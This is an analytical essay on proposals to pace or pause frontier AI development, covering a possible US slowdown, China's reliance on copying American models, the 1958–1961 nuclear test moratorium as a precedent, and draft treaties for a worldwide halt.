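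Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. He had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that companies needed to pace frontier development. He also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

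In November Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would give the authorities some control over the pace of progress. It would also impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. He still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later he said he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

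### What had changed by December

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training, and that it has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The White House has recommended measures like embedded evaluators to the whole industry and has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to pace its AI development.

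These measures would delay AI progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If developers observed the 14-day wait from now on, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges.

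The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the lost time is recoverable because research continues during the postponement. In the formula for permanent delay, losing two and a half days out of 42 means the remaining work keeps progress at about 94 per cent of its normal pace.

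In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that reaching the dangerous stage might take six more generations of models, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

### Slower training, later release and less publication

Nobody has settled what "pacing" means in practice, as Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. A company could train new models more slowly, release them later or publish less about how it made them. What followers could copy would depend on which of these it chose.

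If American companies train more slowly, the better models do not exist yet, so nobody can copy or steal them. Followers can still learn from existing models until they have nothing useful left to learn from them. A waiting period slows training indirectly, by preventing a company from using its newest model in its own research. But if the company released the model before the wait was over, a Chinese developer could use it for research while the company could not.

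If companies delay only the release of their models, they keep advancing their own frontier. Suppose a company starts holding every finished model for three months. Its customers get each model three months late, but the delay does not grow, because the company still finishes new models at the old pace. A follower that can learn only from released models ends up three months further behind the company's best unreleased model.

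Thieves can steal an AI before its release. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a cybersecurity start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. A government's hackers could presumably do more. Harjas worries most about the theft of an AI that can do research by itself. In the simple model, stealing an ordinary AI narrows the gap once, but stealing an automated researcher would also raise h, the thief's own rate of invention, to the extent that the thief had chips to run it.

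Publishing less would hide a company's methods, but followers could still distil any model it released. Universities and other American companies would also lose access to those methods, and so might slow down as much as Chinese developers. Amodei would not want companies to stop publishing altogether, because he hopes that rivals will adopt one another's safety methods.

### How far China would get without new American models

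Amodei's limit assumes that the American lead is fixed, so companies seven months ahead can delay by up to seven months without falling behind. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that policymakers should instead ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down even though no deal with China was possible.

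They divide Chinese AI capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, spying, staff who return from the United States, and Chinese researchers' use of American models. It also comes from training environments that Chinese companies buy, in which models practise tasks by trial and error. If American progress slowed, much of the US-derived part would slow too, and the American lead would last longer than the measured lag suggests.

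The simple model gives a rough estimate of how long China would take to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If China's homegrown work alone could sustain three quarters of its present pace, China would catch up in 7 × ln(4/3) / (1/4) months, or about eight. If homegrown work could sustain only a quarter of the present pace, catching up would take 7 × ln 4 / (3/4) months, or about thirteen.

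The table adds two variations. In one, American companies continue at half their old pace instead of halting. In the other, they halt and also halve the speed of copying, perhaps by blocking distillation. The figures show how many months China takes to catch up.

| Homegrown share of China's pace | American halt | American progress at half pace | American halt, with copying half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
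| three quarters | 8.1 | 19.4 | 8.6 |
| a quarter | 12.9 | never | 17.1 |

If American companies slow to half pace, whether the United States loses its lead depends on the homegrown share. With a share of three quarters, China catches up after 19 months, by which time American companies have given up nearly ten months of progress. With a share of a quarter, the lead shrinks but levels off at about 2.3 months of progress at the old pace. At half pace, American companies would need 4.7 months to make that much progress, so the measured lag would fall only from 7 months to 4.7.

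Measures against copying also help much more if China depends heavily on it. During a halt, they gain the United States about four months if the homegrown share is a quarter, but less than three weeks if it is three quarters. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

Their division doesn't quite fit this calculation, because some of the US-derived part would survive a slowdown. Smuggled chips would keep working, and smugglers could buy more. Chinese developers would also keep the answers they had already collected from American models. The formula should therefore use the share that would continue if American *models* stopped improving, which is larger than the strictly homegrown share.

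### Evidence about the homegrown share

China's lag in computing power is the best reason to think that the share is small. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", and above all on making its own AI chips in large numbers. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026).

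A country with a ninth of the leader's computing power can advance as fast as the leader if its supply grows at the same rate. The growth rate therefore matters more than the current ratio, and for Chinese-made chips the trend looks poor. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China makes up some of the difference with smuggled chips and rented time in foreign data centres.

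American export controls keep these chips scarce, and Amodei wants to maintain the controls during a slowdown. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. If the controls failed, China would speed up just as the American companies slowed down. The controls also make distillation more valuable to China, because it is partly a way to offset the shortage of chips, according to AsiaOne. Restricting both chips and distillation would probably do more than the two measures would separately.

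China's inventions are evidence for a larger share. *America First*, an essay on the website mtslive, says that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques now central to American model design, but also that Moonshot's Kimi K3 "is definitely borrowing something from US models". Chinese companies also build on one another's work. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, people in the industry explain that a company can take one of DeepSeek's open base models and do only the later stages of training itself. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence that earlier DeepSeek and Kimi models used computation more efficiently than American ones.

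A more serious problem is that the share could change once copying became harder. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues, as Lambert does, that distillation mostly gives a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning. China has plenty of experts who could write the starting data by hand. Its companies prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble, and Zyphra distils for the same reason. Blocking distillation might therefore hold China back for some months while it produced its own data, but much less after that. The simple model keeps h fixed, so it leaves out this recovery and probably makes a long American slowdown look safer than it would be.

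American companies may also find distillation hard to stop. They can block direct attacks fairly easily, but Chinese developers can buy records of other people's conversations with American models, as Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

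The crackdown could eventually show how much Chinese developers depend on copying. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But the crackdown has coincided with tighter export controls, so it would be hard to tell which caused the lag. By Raschka's measure, the best open Chinese model was still only about three months behind in early December.

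### Would China take the lead?

Sacks's objection assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present pace, which the evidence on copying makes unlikely. *America First* calls it very plausible that slowing American models would also slow open models elsewhere. But even if Chinese developers slowed, they could still overtake American companies that slowed more, or that slowed for long enough.

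Parrack is more optimistic, and thinks pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so its advantage in computing power increasingly becomes an advantage in speed. The United States could therefore slow down now and still be able to pull away later. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If five American companies shared the country's chips equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project that used everything China had. A company working at half pace might not keep that lead.

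China may not be trying to lead now. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means catching up in chipmaking, copying or matching American models, and winning by using AI in factories and infrastructure. This strategy works less well if the leader slows down, because there is less to follow. The Chinese government might also respond to a stalled leader by putting more money into original research.

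Lifland draws a different conclusion from the short American lead. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and would probably require an agreement with China because the lead is only months long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. According to the figures in the table, the United States would keep its lead after a halt of several months for negotiations under either share, but would lose it after a halt of a year if the share were three quarters.

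Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would work better if China depended more on American chips and models, because it would then have more to lose.

### Objections to the race and to who sets the pace

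Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. A country might lead in benchmark scores, cyberattacks, robots or the number of factories using AI while another leads in the rest. A better model cannot produce drones without minerals, factories, engineers and energy. A lead matters only if it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, and if it lasts beyond the next model release.

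Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet when he writes about China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. A large American lead might itself cause a conflict if China decided to attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent.

These are good reasons to distrust a single figure for "the lead", and any limit on slowing down that is based on one. But a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI can find serious weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, even if the leader has fewer factories. A slowdown could allow for this by letting work on cyber defence continue while holding back other research.

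Other critics ask why companies should decide the pace at all, when they profit from speed and also from rules that burden smaller rivals. Sacks said that if companies did not slow down voluntarily, their calls for a slowdown would look like an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Lifland expects that government decisions to block models will be contentious, because the science of risk assessment is poor, but prefers them to trusting companies to judge their own risks. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further by forcing a pause and outlawing the most advanced AI.

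Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and proposes a law partly for that reason. Voluntary restraint is likely to be modest. Anthropic chose to wait 14 days while proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone, presumably because a company that waits alone loses ground to its American rivals as well as to China.

### If China took the lead

If the United States slowed too much and China moved ahead, American companies would become followers. They would have skilled engineers, some practice at copying, and more chips than the leader. American developers already build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes these models as efficient and easy to adapt, and notes that the Chinese government supports their development.

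If the Chinese leader published its weights, American companies could run the leading model on their own machines within days. They could study it, modify it and use it to produce as much training data as they liked, without fake accounts or spies. They would not automatically learn how to make the next one, because the weights do not include the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments. But they would have the leader's last released model, so they would have less time to make up.

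A Chinese company might stop releasing open weights once it was ahead. Open weights help a follower win users from better closed models, and Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether the business strategies behind them will last. The Chinese government could also forbid their release for security reasons. If the company still sold access to its model, American companies could distil it, as Chinese companies have done with Claude. If only the company and the government could use it, Americans would have to rely on leaks and might not know that they had fallen behind.

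How far ahead China would get again depends on the homegrown share. After a two-year American halt that began with a seven-month lead, China would be twelve months of progress ahead if its share were three quarters, but less than three months ahead if it were one quarter. American companies could recover most of that progress soon after restarting if Chinese companies released their model weights, but under complete secrecy they would have to rediscover it without the kind of foreign partners who helped American stem-cell scientists recover after 2001.

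## A worldwide halt with secret work: nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961, and AI

If every country stopped developing AI, American companies would have no open foreign project to learn from afterwards. Any progress during the halt would have to come from permitted research or a project that broke the rules. The nearest precedent is the moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed for almost three years. All three continued their research during the moratorium, which ended when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing.

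### The test moratorium

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the three powers carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. The fallout frightened people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did, and the three governments agreed to start negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva on 31 October. All three hurried through some last tests in September and October, including the Soviet Union, despite its March announcement. The last two Soviet tests came in early November, after the talks had opened.

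No treaty bound any of them to continue the halt. When the one-year American halt ran out, Eisenhower extended it by two months. He overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which, Time reported, were uneasy because the halt was seriously hindering weapons research. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The negotiators in Geneva could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets regarded such visits as spying.

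The weapons laboratories stayed open during the halt. American scientists kept designing and calculating, and did small experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. They could not test new designs at full scale, so they accumulated ideas faster than they could check them.

France took no part in the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and three more by the end of April 1961. France was free to advance while the leading powers paused their tests, but it was nearly fifteen years behind the United States and was mostly repeating what others had done. Its tests affected politics more than technology. The Soviet government complained that an American ally was still testing, and later gave the French tests as one of its reasons for resuming its own.

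### The resumption

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and had carried out 57 tests by the end of the year, including the largest human-made explosion ever. A series that size takes more than a few days to organise, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told weapons scientists in July to expect new tests in the autumn.

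American officials had worried that the Soviets were already testing in secret, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. But Russia's later official list of Soviet tests shows none between November 1958 and September 1961. The Soviets got their head start from preparations that the moratorium did not forbid.

The Americans had very little warning. They learned of the announcement through intelligence before Moscow broadcast it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, and the first took place ten days later. The new American series of atmospheric tests began on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets had resumed testing.

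Politics caused part of that delay. Kennedy worried about world opinion and had to persuade the British prime minister to let him use Christmas Island in the Pacific. But the United States was also unprepared. On 16 August 1961, two weeks before the Soviet announcement, the Air Force had disbanded its unit for supporting atmospheric tests. In 1963, when a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the government set up a programme to keep the equipment and skills for such tests ready in case the treaty failed.

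### What the two sides lost

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the moratorium had delayed their weapons. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said that his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead and could not be allowed to keep its advantage. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". The American and Soviet complaints can both be right, because a halt delays the leader's next weapon but also preserves the leader's advantage, which gives the follower a reason to end it.

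Nobody seems to have estimated how many years of progress either side lost, but we can compare the number of tests. At their average pace between 1953 and 1958, the three powers would have conducted about 110 tests during the 34 months of the moratorium. The United States and the Soviet Union then conducted more than 200 between September 1961 and the end of 1962, about 150 more than they would have at their old pace. By this crude measure, they made up all the missed tests within sixteen months.

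The comparison overstates the rebound, because testing was already speeding up before the halt and might have continued to. The number of tests is also a poor measure of what scientists learned from them. Still, the moratorium is one of the few cases in which an activity stopped for political reasons and then resumed at a faster pace than before.

Neither superpower seems to have achieved this by copying the other. Soviet spies had stolen American bomb designs in the 1940s, but by 1961 each country had its own large laboratories and backlog of designs to test. Britain, by contrast, could benefit from American research during the halt, because a 1958 agreement gave it access to American information about designing and testing weapons. In 1962 it began testing at the American site in Nevada.

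The weapons laboratories also had government funding throughout the moratorium, an advantage that AI companies might lack because they depend on investors who expect better models.

### Proposals for a worldwide AI halt

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to prevent *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with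 no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before the next closest developer did.

The draft limits the total number of calculations a developer may use to train a model.

| Activity | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Forbidden |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using methods on an approved list |
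| Training a model with fewer than 10²² calculations | Allowed |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ calculations | Forbidden |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Forbidden |
| Using existing models, and building narrow AI such as self-driving cars | Allowed |
| Making AI chips | Allowed, but the coalition tracks new chips |

These limits would prevent developers from even repeating DeepSeek's training of R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored facility.

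The research ban is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say they are unhappy about it too, but they include it because a limit on calculations gets weaker as methods improve. If the number of calculations needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that now needs a hundred times the limit will fit under it in about four years. If the number falls 16-fold a year, the lower of MIRI's own estimates for catch-up progress, it will take about 20 months. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) likewise expects that limiting computing power alone would not pause AI, because training data and algorithms would keep improving.

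If the research ban worked, the rate of progress during the halt (g′) would be close to zero. The permanent delay would be almost as long as the halt, less any time developers could recover by using better chips. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. They suggest the conditions for ending the halt could include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and agreement among experts that the methods work.

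#### Proposals from 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a less restrictive proposal, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that companies continue to build better models until 2035, under a ceiling that both countries raise together.

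Plan A's rules for research are almost the opposite of the MIRI draft's. Companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Chip production also keeps growing. In Nelson and Phelps's terms, the theoretical level of technology would keep rising while the technology in use did not advance. So the world would probably recover more of the lost time after Plan A's pause than after a MIRI-style halt of the same length.

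Alexander gives several reasons for not pausing much longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, as the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons did. Chips and algorithms would improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous model. A long pause would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers AI could help with, such as pandemics.

In the United States, Sanders (2026) called on 20 September 2026 for a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Three days later, lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If a permanent ban worked, development would not resume, so there would be no recovery to estimate.

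Most other proposals expect the halt to end, but few specify how. Finke examined agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Washington Naval Treaty, and found that none set definite conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a halt of fixed length, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for continuing safely. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the other countries would have some time to respond if an outsider started building one.

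### How fast a secret project could advance

A secret project would have far less computing power than the companies that had stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. It calculates that a project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself.

One of Gan's assumptions gives roughly the same answer as that estimate, which may seem too long because companies racing at full speed in the same scenario would need only a year or so. Gan assumes that developers must quadruple their research computing power to double their pace. A project with 1.5 per cent of the normal computing power would then advance at about an eighth of the normal pace (the square root of 0.015) and need eight years to do a year's work. If pace were proportional to computing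 power, it would need 67 years.

A single discovery could speed up a secret project. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the computation needed for a given performance about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. If a secret project found something similar, and its experiments also needed only a seventh as much computation, its pace would rise from an eighth to about a third of normal. A contributor to the online discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a* replies that architectural leaps that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare. That is fairly reassuring about a halt of a few years, but less so about one lasting decades, because researchers would have many chances to find an exception.

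More chips would also make a secret project faster. Gan calculates how long a joint pause could last before growing computing power made a secret advance too quick to answer. In the main example, both countries have enough reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. This rises to 25.5 months if they also commit to safety research that the other can verify, and to nearly 32 if they make no such commitment but monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose these inputs as illustrations, so the exact figures should be given little weight. But all three periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A. A pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, quicker responses or slower growth in computing power.

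### When others can copy secret work

Progress by a secret project reduces everyone else's delay only if they can get hold of it. The formula for permanent delay needs one more term to allow for this:

D(1 − c · g′/g)

As before, D is the length of the halt and g′/g is the project's pace as a share of the normal pace. The new term, c, is the share of the project's progress that other developers can use without repeating the work.

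Suppose a halt lasts five years and the secret project is the only source of progress. If its owner publishes all its methods and models when the halt ends, c is 1 and the formula is the same as before. If the coalition finds the project after four years, shuts it down and keeps its files and staff, others can eventually use four fifths of what it would have achieved, so c is 0.8. If its methods leak after three years and none of its later work gets out, c is 0.6.

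Other developers might instead learn what the project's AI can do, but not how it works. They would have to repeat the research, but they would know that it could succeed, and they could avoid some dead ends. If this saved them a quarter of the usual time, c would be 0.25. If they never learned of the project, c would be zero and they would lose the full five years.

The table shows everyone else's permanent delay, in years, for projects of different speeds. The percentages are the share of normal computing power each project would need under Gan's assumption.

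| What happens to the secret work | An eighth of normal pace (1.5%) | A third of normal pace (11%) | Two thirds of normal pace (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner publishes everything | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| The coalition takes it over after four years | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Its methods leak after three years | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Others learn only that it succeeded | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Nobody else learns of it | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

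Even if a project that used only the missing 1.5 per cent of chips published everything, other developers would recover only seven and a half months of the five years lost. To recover most of that time, they would need the results of a project with nearly half of the normal computing power, which would more likely belong to a large country that had openly refused to join.

These figures assume that the project starts at the frontier. A project that started behind, as France did in nuclear weapons, would spend years repeating old work to catch up before it produced anything new. Under Plan A, a secret project would be partly a follower, because it could read everyone else's published research. Others would therefore already know some of what leaked from it.

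What gets out also matters. A leaked model would be useful immediately but would not show developers how to make the next one. Leaked methods would take months and many chips to use. A takeover could provide both, along with people who remembered which experiments had failed. The estimate for a leak is probably too optimistic. It assumes that all the important results from the first three years get out, but most of what East Germany's spies sent home made little difference.

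### Would progress rebound?

Even without a secret project, developers might advance unusually fast after a halt by using the chips and methods accumulated during it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives this as a reason to worry about Plan A. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes AI's self-improvement about five times as fast. At that rate, a leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's milder assumption, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could also immediately use all the published algorithms the consortium had forbidden.

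Such a rebound, however fast, could save at most the time that the remaining work would have taken. Suppose developers stop in 2030 with a year of work left before superintelligence, and start again in 2040. Even if they finish that work in a day, superintelligence arrives nine years late. An overhang can recover a larger share of a short pause that comes early. In Gan's example, developers recover about half of a one-year or two-year pause because they have 18 months of work left to speed up.

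The blog Bayesian Investor is much more pessimistic about recovery. It models a two-year pause from the start of 2028, assuming spending on training falls by 90 per cent and capabilities advance at a fifth of their normal pace. After the pause, regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted pace. In the model, the leading AI companies immediately lose 69 per cent of their market value and chipmakers lose 56 per cent. AI revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion, a level it would have reached about five and a half years earlier without the pause.

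Most of that delay comes from the assumed regulation. By the formula, the pause itself would add 1.6 years, while ten years at half pace would add another five. The predicted fall in the stock market also hardly depends on the length of the pause, at 27.5 per cent for a one-year pause and 29.6 per cent for a four-year one. The model therefore gives little reason to think a pause would prevent a rebound if full-speed development were legal again afterwards.

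The two forecasts also differ about chips. Forethought follows Plan A in assuming that the world keeps building them at a great rate, while Bayesian Investor expects chipmakers to lose more than half their value. Demand for chips during a pause depends largely on how useful AI already is when development stops. Under Plan A, that happens when AI can do most office work, so customers would probably pay for as many chips as factories could make. The MIRI draft would stop development much earlier, so demand would depend on existing products. In Bayesian Investor's model, AI revenue falls by only 2 per cent in the first year of the pause, but it would have grown by 63 per cent without one. Chipmakers would keep many customers but have much less reason to expand.

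Staff might be easier to keep than investors. The research that Scher and colleagues want to ban requires skills that, they think, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have. Paying 10,000 of them $350,000 a year would cost $3.5 billion, which large governments could easily afford. Governments did keep their weapons scientists employed during the test moratorium. But AI researchers would have to spend the halt on permitted work, such as safety, so they would know the existing models very well but be out of practice at making more capable ones.

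The speed of a rebound also depends on whether developers can predict when the halt will end. Finke points out that if they were confident an agreement would lapse on a fixed date, they could prepare in the months before, much as Soviet weapons scientists did in the summer of 1961. Under the MIRI draft, they could not count on any date, because the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions. Investors would probably wait until the ban had ended before paying for new chips and research teams.
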